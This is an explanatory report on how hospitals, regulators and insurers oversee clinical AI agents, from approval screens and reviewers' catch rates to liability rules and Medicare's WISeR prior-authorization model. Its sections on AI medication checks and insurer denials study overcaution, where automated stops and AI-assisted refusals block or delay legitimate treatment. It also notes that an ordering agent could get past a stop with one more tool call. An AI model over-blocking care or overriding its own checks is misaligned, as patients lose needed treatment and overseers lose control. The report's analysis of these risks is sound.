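The scale stops at supervised agents, but "supervised" can have two meanings. Ye and colleagues define L3 agents as placing actions in a queue for explicit review, but their overview of the levels says only that L3 agents act under supervision. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) describes systems that fit only the looser meaning. They send a message to a patient, submit a prior authorization request or update a medication list while a person "nominally supervises" without approving each action. The paper adds that most academic medical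 centers designed their governance for AI that only gives advice. If a vendor calls its agent supervised, the hospital should ask whether any action can take effect before somebody approves it.

A doctor can also approve a rule in advance instead of approving each action. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take without requiring a clinician to approve each dose. Rajiva Gupta, a physician in India, writes in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help.

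The woman's doctor could approve a similar rule, under which the assistant renews the order for 50 mg once daily each morning as long as her creatinine clearance stays below 30 mL/min. The rule covers only the changes the doctor thought of. If the woman starts to bleed, her clearance may stay the same, and the assistant will then renew the drug. The doctor therefore also has to specify what should stop the renewals, such as a fall in her blood count.

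Another option is to let the agent act and have someone review its actions afterwards. This works for a clinic appointment that staff can move back. It can also work for tablets if a pharmacist reviews the order before the patient collects them. It doesn't work for an injection that a nurse gives ten minutes after the order becomes active.

### What a reviewer has to see

An opinion article, KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), proposes that no clinical recommendation from an AI should carry authority without "explicit, documented human attestation". It calls for clear labels on AI-generated content, defined expectations for the clinician's review, audit trails that demonstrate meaningful engagement, and governance bodies with clinical oversight. A hospital still has to decide what to put on the screen. A box with the words "Approve enoxaparin order?" and a button would produce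 a documented approval, but the doctor would learn nothing from it. A more useful screen might look like this:

```
DRAFT by dosing assistant, not yet active
Enoxaparin 50 mg under the skin, once daily

Weight        50 kg       measured 5 Oct 2026
Creatinine    1.2 mg/dL   measured 5 Oct 2026
Clearance     29.5 mL/min (lower dose applies below 30)

Other active anticoagulant orders: none found
Not searched: old notes, outside pharmacies
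```

The screen shows the dates and the gaps in the search. It also shows the clearance next to its threshold, so the doctor can see that a small error in either measurement would change the dose.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, plans to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for decision-support tools, according to *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* (Pierce, 2026). The standards could require a tool to cite its evidence and explain its output.

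*Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the technology company Cognizant, argues that it is hard to hold clinicians accountable for defects deep inside an AI system unless they can see how confident the system is. But a confidence score would not help with the woman's outdated weight, because a correct calculation would presumably score just as high with an outdated weight as with a current one.

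The approval also has to apply to the exact order the doctor saw. Suppose the assistant changes the dose after she opens the draft but before she signs it, because a new patient weight has been recorded. If the EHR stores only "doctor-17 approved draft 88", her signature covers a dose she never read. The host can prevent this by giving each version of the draft its own number and accepting a signature only for the version on the screen. If the draft changes, the doctor has to review it again.

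The reviewer also needs the right knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to a section of the AMA, reprints the association's existing policy, which calls for a "qualified human" at specified points in clinical decisions. The policy defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Taken literally, this definition excludes the pharmacist, who may be more likely than the doctor to catch a wrong dose of enoxaparin. The policy also recommends that physicians apply their judgment earlier in the plan of care as the potential for harm rises. For a dangerous drug, that could mean the doctor chooses the drug and the assistant only calculates the dose.

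It is hard to prove afterwards that a review was meaningful. A log can show that a doctor signed two seconds after the draft appeared, too soon for her to have read it. But a two-minute gap might mean that she checked every value or that she took a phone call. If a hospital sets a minimum wait before the Sign button works, delays will get longer, but the reviews may not improve.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

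Suppose a doctor reviews 60 drafts a day, 2% of the drafts contain an error, and she catches 80% of the errors. She then sees 1.2 wrong drafts a day on average and misses 20% of them:

60 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.24 missed errors a day

That is about one every four days, or 88 a year. The result depends heavily on the catch rate.

| Errors caught | Missed errors per day | One missed error about every |
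|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.06 | 17 days |
| 90% | 0.12 | 8 days |
| 80% | 0.24 | 4 days |
| 50% | 0.60 | 40 hours |
| 20% | 0.96 | 25 hours |

These numbers are invented, and many of the errors would be harmless, but the example shows that approval reduces errors without eliminating them. If a hospital goes from 60 drafts to 600 and the error and catch rates stay the same, it will miss ten times as many errors.

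The catch rate probably won't stay constant, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output with less scrutiny than it needs. At an error rate of 2%, 49 of every 50 drafts are correct, so a doctor who has signed hundreds of correct drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. If a new model halves the error rate to 1% but the doctor relaxes and catches only half of the errors, she misses 0.30 errors a day instead of 0.24, and more errors reach patients even though the model makes fewer.

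The doctor can review the 60 drafts in 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, but she needs two hours at two minutes each. If the hospital bought the assistant to save time, it has an incentive to choose the faster pace, so it should measure the share of errors she catches as well as the minutes saved.

It can do this by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, as long as the host never commits them, even if the doctor signs. These drafts should also stay out of the real chart, where a nurse might act on them. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If doctors catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. In the example above, that means anywhere from one missed error every two days to one every two weeks.

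A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. If a pharmacist independently caught 80% of what the doctor missed, about one error would get through every three weeks. The second review adds nothing if both rely on the same outdated weight in the chart.

### Stanford's discharge summaries

Stanford Health Care tested a review process of this kind with text instead of orders. When a patient leaves the hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary for whoever provides care next, and part of it describes the patient's stay. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports the results, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open*.

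For ten weeks, 11 physicians on one inpatient unit received drafts of the hospital-course section by secure email from MedAgentBrief, a system running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each night, the system wrote a first draft from the patient's admission history and latest note. It then revised the draft using the other notes in chronological order, checked the draft against those notes and added citations. The physicians could use or ignore the drafts.

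The system produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges. Physicians used its text in the final documents for 57% of the discharges, or about 219 patients. They also rated 100 summaries for safety.

| Finding in the 100 rated summaries | Share |
|---|---|
| Something missing | 25% |
| Something inaccurate | 20% |
| Something invented | 2% |
| No potential for harm, even without editing | 88% |

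One summary was rated likely to cause moderate harm. Two independent investigators then examined it and concluded that the clinical instruction in question posed no risk.

The omissions were usually plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, or details that the draft mentioned but did not emphasize enough. The researchers considered these omissions clinically relevant but noted that physicians could identify them during review and that the omissions didn't change immediate decisions. However, the physicians themselves reported the omissions, so the 25% excludes any they overlooked, and the study can't show what share of errors they caught.

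The ratings also cover only about 8% of the drafts. If physicians tended to rate the summaries that caught their attention, the true error rates could be lower. If they rated mainly when they had time, they may have read those summaries more carefully than usual.

More than 65% of the physicians thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. A small saving may be a good sign, because reading a draft properly and correcting it takes time.

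The average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers called clinically meaningful. But only ten physicians answered the survey. Burnout scores rose for two of them, and three reported a higher cognitive load.

This is only indirect evidence about reviewing orders. The Stanford physicians found an omission in one draft out of four, which gave them a good reason to keep reading closely. A doctor who finds an error in one order out of 50 has less reason to do so. A summary also leaves the next clinician a chance to ask about something unclear, whereas a pharmacy may fill a wrong order as written. But an order has few fields, so a careful reviewer can check them all. Estimating how often reviewers catch errors in orders requires tests with orders.

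### Whether people and AI do better together

Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who used AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse.

If a clinician and an AI together do worse than the clinician would have done alone, the AI's wrong answers may have misled her; if they do worse than the AI would have done alone, she may have rejected some of its right answers. A hospital has to make reviewers more skeptical to fix the first problem and more willing to accept the AI's output to fix the second. The overall gain of seven points doesn't show which problem was more common or how often clinicians catch wrong output.

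Gupta suspects that the problem varies with experience, and that senior clinicians may dismiss AI while younger ones accept it uncritically. In an AMA survey (2026), 88% of physicians were concerned that AI could cause physicians to lose some of their skills, especially those with ten years or less in practice. A doctor who rarely calculates doses herself may become worse at noticing a wrong one. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) therefore makes it a duty of the profession to preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires. A hospital could do this by having its doctors regularly work through some cases without the assistant.

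Better decisions also don't always improve health. Gupta mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but didn't significantly reduce treatment failures.

### Utah's prescription renewals

According to Tyroch, Utah has allowed the technology company Doctronic to have its AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, in a pilot project with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has drafted a model law for an autonomous AI provider.

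A renewal is easier than a first prescription because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose. Delay can also do harm. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment for three weeks may go without them unless software renews the prescription.

But a renewal is also a chance to notice that something has changed. Suppose the woman with the clot also takes lisinopril for her blood pressure. The drug can raise potassium and affect the kidneys, so doctors usually test her blood periodically. A clinician who sees the renewal request may notice that her last test was 18 months ago. Software can check this too, and more consistently, if it has access to her results. If it has only her answers, it may renew the drug for a patient who feels well but has a dangerous potassium level.

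Some supporters of autonomous care argue that a doctor's involvement will eventually make care worse. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a viewpoint in *JAMA* that expects AI alone to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in "cognitive medical functions". The viewpoint argues that AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it lose skills. It predicts that AI will probably be ready for "maybe many" such workflows by 2030.

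This argument works only if reviewers spoil enough correct drafts. In the example with 60 drafts a day, the doctor corrects 0.96 of the 1.2 errors, but she also sees 58.8 correct drafts. Her review does more harm than good if she changes more than about 1.6% of those for the worse, or one in 61. At 1%, she adds about 0.59 errors, and at 2%, about 1.18.

With a model that makes a tenth as many errors, review would break even if reviewers spoiled about 0.16% of correct drafts, or one in 620. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a hospital could reasonably accept several harmless changes to prevent one overdose. Still, the calculation shows that the two sides would have to measure how often reviewers correct wrong orders and how often they spoil correct ones.

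The viewpoint is a prediction. Two of its authors, the chief executive of Curai Health and the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, work in businesses that could profit if it comes true. MIRA's lead over physicians is some evidence for the prediction, but that lead was measured on simulated patients. The analysis of 52 studies partly supports it, since a clinician working with AI often did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

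Many physicians reject autonomous prescribing. Tyroch's resolution, which the AMA section received in March 2026, calls for the association to draft model legislation that would bar AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also seeks to prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". At its annual meeting in June, the AMA adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool and oppose its use as an autonomous decision-maker. Physicians also have a financial interest in the matter, since renewals are part of their work. Their strongest argument is that a patient may need someone who can notice a problem the software was not checking for.

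A state or a hospital can test a renewal agent in stages. At first, a physician approves each renewal before it takes effect. If the results are good, she reviews renewals the same day, and later only a sample of them. Each stage has to include enough renewals to justify moving to the next. If physicians find no serious errors in 300 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. Good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence of safety with anticoagulants, so each group of drugs needs its own count. A physician who approves everything will report no errors, so the planted drafts would be useful here as well.

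### Where the law requires human review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support programs from the medical devices that the FDA regulates. Among other conditions, the program must support a health professional's decisions and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. This condition requires only that she be able to review the basis, so the program's legal status doesn't change if she approves every recommendation without doing so.

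A program that places a live order by itself does more than support a professional's decision, so it is hard to fit into this exception. The same is true of software that advises patients directly, such as UpDoc, which went through FDA clearance.

Decision-support software can have serious faults even when a clinician can review all its output. Cognizant gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In an external study, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Hospitals used it as decision-support software without FDA clearance, so only their own governance applied. A doctor can reject a false alarm, but she has nothing to review when the model misses a case. An ordering agent has the same weakness when it fails to draft an order that the patient needs. The host can reduce this weakness by showing the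 doctor what the agent considered but decided not to order.

FDA clearance doesn't determine who may prescribe or whether a doctor acted carefully. The Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* explains that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and that AI products and clinicians' accountability for using them fall under different frameworks. It describes oversight as a widely accepted duty of physicians but notes disagreement about what oversight means once AI is involved in more decisions.

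H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, is a House bill that would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if the FDA had authorized it and state law let it prescribe the drug. The bill would not itself require a physician to approve each prescription, so any such requirement would have to come from the state or the FDA. Tyroch's resolution describes the bill only as introduced. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

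The AMA section's proposal would work mainly through state laws. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation that could have blocked such laws, but Tyroch notes that the Senate's version of the bill left it out.

The EU's AI Act requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to oversee it. According to Cognizant's summary of Article 26, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and immediately report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

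This duty does not require a person to approve every action. A hospital might be able to meet it with a trained pharmacist who monitors an ordering agent and can stop it, even if some orders go live without her approval. A junior doctor who has to ask a manager before turning off a faulty agent does not have the authority that the duty requires.

The EU has postponed these duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as many medical devices. Software that calculates drug doses may therefore fall under the later date, while an agent that only schedules routine appointments may not be high-risk.

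### Who is responsible for the action

On 13 October 2026, the AMA published a governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in the National Law Review, quotes its central principle: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework is not binding. It sets out four questions, which a hospital could answer like this for the dosing assistant:

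| The AMA's question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What clinical function does the AI perform? | It drafts enoxaparin orders for adults on the wards |
| What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Tests on the hospital's past cases, including patients with weak kidneys; a wrong dose could cause serious bleeding |
| What may it do, and under what conditions? | It may create drafts, which a doctor has to sign |
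| Who is responsible for the risks and outcomes? | The hospital for the permissions, the developer for known faults, the doctor for her review |

The AMA recommends frequent reassessment of the evidence and the permissions. If the developer replaces the model, the hospital's test results may no longer apply, and the hospital may have to withdraw a permission. Reassessment matters more when an agent works without approval. Vaidya (2026) points out in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that a wrong decision by such an agent could seriously harm a patient before a clinician can step in.

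The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. If the woman receives 70 mg twice daily and bleeds, the main responsibility would depend on how the order came about.

| What happened | Who would probably bear most of the responsibility |
|---|---|
| The screen hid the date of the weight, and the doctor signed | Whoever designed the screen, and the hospital if it knew about the problem |
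| The screen showed that the weight was a year old, and the doctor signed | The doctor |
| The hospital let the assistant place live orders, and nobody saw this one | The hospital, and the developer if the system failed |
| The hospital made doctors use the assistant and gave them no way to correct its orders | The hospital |

These answers apply the AMA's principles, and a court might reach different ones. Under the principles, more than one party can also be responsible. In the case where nobody saw the order, the hospital had the authority to require approval, but the developer may have been the only one who knew how often the assistant used old weights.

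Older AMA policy, which Tyroch reprints, is more specific about autonomous systems. It says their developers must accept liability for harm caused directly by a system failure or misdiagnosis, and carry suitable insurance. If an organization requires the use of an AI system in a way that prevents people from reducing the risk, it should bear all the liability. The policy also opposes "gag clauses", which forbid customers from disclosing faults or injuries. Such a clause could keep a hospital from learning that the assistant had used old weights elsewhere.

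At the end of October, the AMA added a brief on liability. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that it criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's legal costs or damages. A hospital that has signed one in the vendor's favor may have to pay even when a court blames the vendor's software for the injury. The hospital's lawyers therefore need to read the contract before anyone decides which actions the agent may take without approval.

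According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA's delegates went further on 9 November and committed the association to pushing for laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. When a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician.

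Protecting doctors from lawsuits when they overrule the assistant could make their reviews more honest, because a doctor who fears being sued may sign a draft she doubts. But broad protection could also cover a doctor who carelessly rejects a correct warning, so a law would need to distinguish careless rejections from reasonable ones. The proposal on defects also leaves a gap. If the hospital's record contained the patient's old weight and the assistant used it as designed, the vendor could argue that its product had no defect.

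In the AMA's survey of physicians, 81% already used AI in their work, and respondents ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust in it. But the AMA represents physicians, and its proposals tend to move liability away from them. Developers and hospitals will probably contest some of these proposals in legislatures and in court.

To apply any of these rules after an injury, an investigator has to know what the doctor could see when she signed. The order and her signature don't show whether the date of the weight was on the screen. The hospital should therefore store the approval screen, or the data needed to rebuild it, with each signed order. When nobody signed, it should store a record of the rule that allowed the action. The EU's minimum retention period of six months may be too short for this, because a patient may bring a claim years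 after the injury.

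## When a model may block an action

A model can check the orders that people write, but blocking an order can harm a patient by delaying treatment. Suppose a model reads the doctor's order for 50 mg of enoxaparin once daily at 11 p.m. It mistakes an old warfarin prescription for a current one and holds the order because of the risk of bleeding. The woman's clot then goes untreated until somebody releases the order, and part of the clot could travel to her lungs.

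### Four kinds of block

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes three kinds of stop for drug orders. A soft stop only shows a warning, a hard stop blocks the order, and a "nearly hard stop" blocks it unless the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs the drug. An insurer can also deny payment, which leaves the order valid but often keeps the patient from getting the treatment.

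| Kind of block | What happens to the order | Who can reverse it | How fast, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The doctor sees a message and can sign anyway | The doctor | Seconds |
| Stop with an override | The order waits for a reason or a pharmacist's agreement | The doctor or the pharmacist | Minutes, if someone answers the phone |
| Stop without an override | The EHR rejects the order | Whoever maintains the rule | Hours or days |
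| Denial of payment | The order stands, but the insurer won't pay | The insurer, after a new request or an appeal | Days or weeks |

A wrong warning does the least harm, but even a correct one may not help much, because doctors ignore as many as 95% of safety alerts, according to *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Most of these alerts come from fixed rules and have little relevance to the patient. A hospital that wants to prevent dangerous orders may therefore be tempted to use stronger stops.

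### A trial that ended early

The best test of a stronger stop predates large language models. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a test on orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding on warfarin much more likely. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions with proven importance.

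From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a nearly hard stop or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reports that clinicians could get around the stop by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

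| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The stop clearly changed what clinicians ordered. The share who reordered fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Strom and Schinnar describe the adjusted effect as "88% less likely" to reorder, but that figure is the drop in the odds. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, although a difference remained at the end.

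Four patients in the group with the stop had problems with their treatment. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The university's ethics board ended the trial early because of these cases. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the stop, because it seemed certain to work.

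The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the stop fired for only 52 patients, and about one in 13 of them had a delayed or missed treatment. The trial measured orders, not bleeding, so it can't show whether the stop prevented more harm than it caused. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

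The rule in this trial was based on a real danger, but it couldn't identify the patients who needed both drugs anyway. A language model that reads the notes might identify some of them. It could also check many more kinds of order than a single drug pair, so it could delay treatment in many more situations.

### A language model as a medication check

Ong and colleagues tested a language model on this wider task. They wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties, with 91 prescribing errors based on real ones from their hospital in Singapore. A panel of pharmacists and physicians judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

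The researchers first compared five models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Access to drug guides and hospital protocols helped the other four but lowered Claude's accuracy from 51% to 49%, so the researchers used Claude without these documents. Six pharmacists from two hospitals then reviewed one set of seven or eight cases with the model's report and a different set without it, at least a day apart. They had 90 minutes for each set. A finding counted as correct only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed a suitable remedy and posed no significant risk to the patient.

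| Who checked the orders | Errors correctly identified | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51% | 35% |
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 52% |
| Pharmacist with the model | 61% | 57% |

Pharmacists working with the model had the best scores, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.38) and could easily be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that pharmacists do better with the model is stronger than its evidence. The model alone caught 52% of serious errors, and pharmacists working with it caught 66%.

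The pharmacists' accuracy on dosing errors, the kind that threatens the woman with the clot, was 52% without the model and 43% with it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model may not have known current or local dosing rules, and they compare the result with a study in which wrong AI predictions misled radiologists.

About two-thirds of the model's flags were wrong. At that rate, finding 46 of the 91 errors would take about 133 flags, and 87 would be false alarms, or about two per patient. Some of these may have pointed to a real problem but proposed an unsuitable remedy. When pharmacists had the model's report, their own flags were correct much more often than the model's, so they probably rejected many of its false alarms. If each flag had blocked an order, patients would have had to wait while a pharmacist rejected the false alarms.

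The study used an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But the cases contained far more errors than most real charts do, roughly one for every six drug orders. When errors are rarer, a larger share of a checker's flags will be false.

### Why most stops can be false

Suppose a hospital's checking model reviews 10,000 orders, of which 1% are dangerous. It flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 5% of the safe ones.

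- dangerous orders stopped: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 90
- safe orders stopped: 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 495

Only 90 of the model's 585 stops, or 15%, are correct. The model judges most safe and most dangerous orders correctly, but safe orders outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on safe orders produces most of the stops. The model also misses ten dangerous orders.

| Dangerous orders | Safe orders wrongly flagged | True stops | False stops | Share of stops that are correct |
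|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9 | About 500 | 2% |

A hospital can increase the share of flagged orders that are actually dangerous by having the model check only types of orders that are more often dangerous, such as anticoagulants for patients with weak kidneys. A vendor's claim that its model "detects 90% of dangerous orders" is of little use without the false-flag rate and the share of checked orders that will be dangerous.

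### Weighing a missed error against a false stop

A check can be worthwhile even if most of its stops are false. In the main example, there are 5.5 false stops for each true one, so the check does more good than harm if letting a dangerous order through is, on average, more than 5.5 times as harmful as delaying a safe one. The check would easily meet that condition if each false stop delayed a blood pressure tablet by five minutes, which does almost no harm, but a two-hour delay to an antibiotic for sepsis could be fatal.

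Other safeguards change this calculation. If a pharmacist would have caught 80% of the 90 dangerous orders anyway, the model prevents only 18 that would otherwise have gone ahead, or one for every 27.5 false stops. At five minutes each, reviewing all 585 stops would also take a pharmacist about 49 hours, during which she couldn't check other orders.

Clinicians need to be able to override a stop whenever the model could be wrong and a delay could hurt the patient, which is the case for nearly every drug order. Strom said that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously" (HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*). His example of a justified one was blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Rejecting an order for 5,000 mg of enoxaparin is similar, because no patient needs that dose. A fixed rule can make both decisions, but a clinician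 should be able to reverse any decision that depends on a language model's reading of the chart.

The override also has to work late at night. The doctor and the nurse should see immediately that the order is on hold and why, since an order that disappears without notice can leave a patient untreated for days. If no pharmacist responds within, say, 15 minutes, the doctor should be able to release the order herself by entering a reason. The checker can also suggest a safer alternative. For example, when it holds an order for 70 mg twice daily, it can show 50 mg once daily beside it, so that the doctor can start treatment while the pharmacist looks into the difference.

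An agent that wrote an order should not be able to use the override, because it could then get past the stop with one more tool call. The hospital also has to decide what happens when the checking model is out of service. Orders from doctors can go to the pharmacist as usual, but live orders from an agent should wait for a person.

If overriding is too easy, doctors will do it by reflex. The hospital can check whether this is happening by reviewing a sample of overrides. When doctors override nine out of ten stops of one kind and are nearly always right, the hospital should turn that stop into a warning or remove it. The hospital can find many of these problems in advance by running the checker silently for a month, recording which orders it would have stopped, and having pharmacists judge those orders.

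### Denials by insurers

An insurer's refusal to pay can have the same effect as canceling a doctor's order. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with bile duct cancer. Her doctors approved her for a liver transplant, which she called her only chance of a cure. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas repeatedly refused to pay. It relented after Smith got help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and she received a new liver in May.

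KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers denied at least one in eight standard prior authorization requests across three insurance markets in 2025. At five large insurers, patients won about half of their appeals. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so this rate doesn't show that half of all denials were wrong. The figures also don't separate out decisions that involved AI.

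Insurers defend prior authorization as a check on unnecessary treatment, which is estimated to cost as much as $100 billion a year. Their trade group, AHIP, told the Los Angeles Times that insurers answer most requests in less than a day. Automation could shorten that time, and refusing an unnecessary procedure can spare the patient its risks.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an earlier program that required approval for regular ambulance rides. An evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But CMS describes the evidence for AI in this work as "nascent", and its examples are mainly about speed.

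Software can speed up approvals without automating denials if it approves the clear cases and leaves the rest to a clinician. A wrongful approval means the insurer pays for care that it didn't have to cover, whereas a wrongful denial can leave the patient without treatment or facing weeks of appeals. Cohere Health, which reviews Medicare requests in Texas, says that its technology automates approvals and is "never used to deny care", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The clinician may still be more ready to deny a request because the software did not approve it.

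Texas Senate Bill 815, a 2025 law, bars insurers and their agents from using AI or other algorithms to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as Pierce reports. Only a qualified person may decide that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. The state's insurance department may audit how insurers use these systems. The phrase "wholly or partly" is broad, and regulators may have to decide whether it covers a reviewer who denies a request after reading only a model's summary.

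In its June 2026 policies against autonomous AI, the AMA also opposes insurers' use of even semiautonomous systems as a substitute for physician review. The policies don't bind insurers. The association wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind a denial. It also calls for annual reviews of the tools and extra audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or the guidelines. Those audits would help catch errors that begin after an update, which a doctor couldn't detect from a single denied request.

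### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model applies to more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies review the authorization requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A doctor may treat a patient without requesting authorization, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so a refusal may come after the treatment.

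The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections against wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS reduces payments for slow or inaccurate work. It also pays a company only once per patient and service, however many times the company reviews the request, and pays nothing for a refusal that is later overturned.

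These rules give a company a reason to decide correctly the first time, but they work best when doctors and patients keep contesting wrongful refusals. If a patient gives up, nobody overturns the refusal, and the company can keep its payment unless a CMS audit finds the mistake. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics also doubt the protection human review offers, because busy clinicians may defer to the software.

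The program started badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records, and Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to make an initial decision within three days. In Ohio, the online portal was still not working on 5 February, a month after its original deadline. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

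Hospitals in Washington said in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who traveled for ten hours to get one back injection. CMS says the program aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. The letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

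A planned change could reduce unnecessary stops by generally exempting doctors with a "gold card" from review for a time. One company, Virtix Health, is looking for doctors with more than 80% of their requests approved, according to its *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program*. As in the drug-order example, checking doctors who rarely make unjustified requests produces mostly false stops. CMS also plans to add more services to the program. An attempt to repeal the program failed in the Senate in July, and the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

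In the first study of the results, published in *JAMA* in October, Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states in the first six months, and the other services on the list fell by 19.5%. Procedures that Medicare had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the decline.

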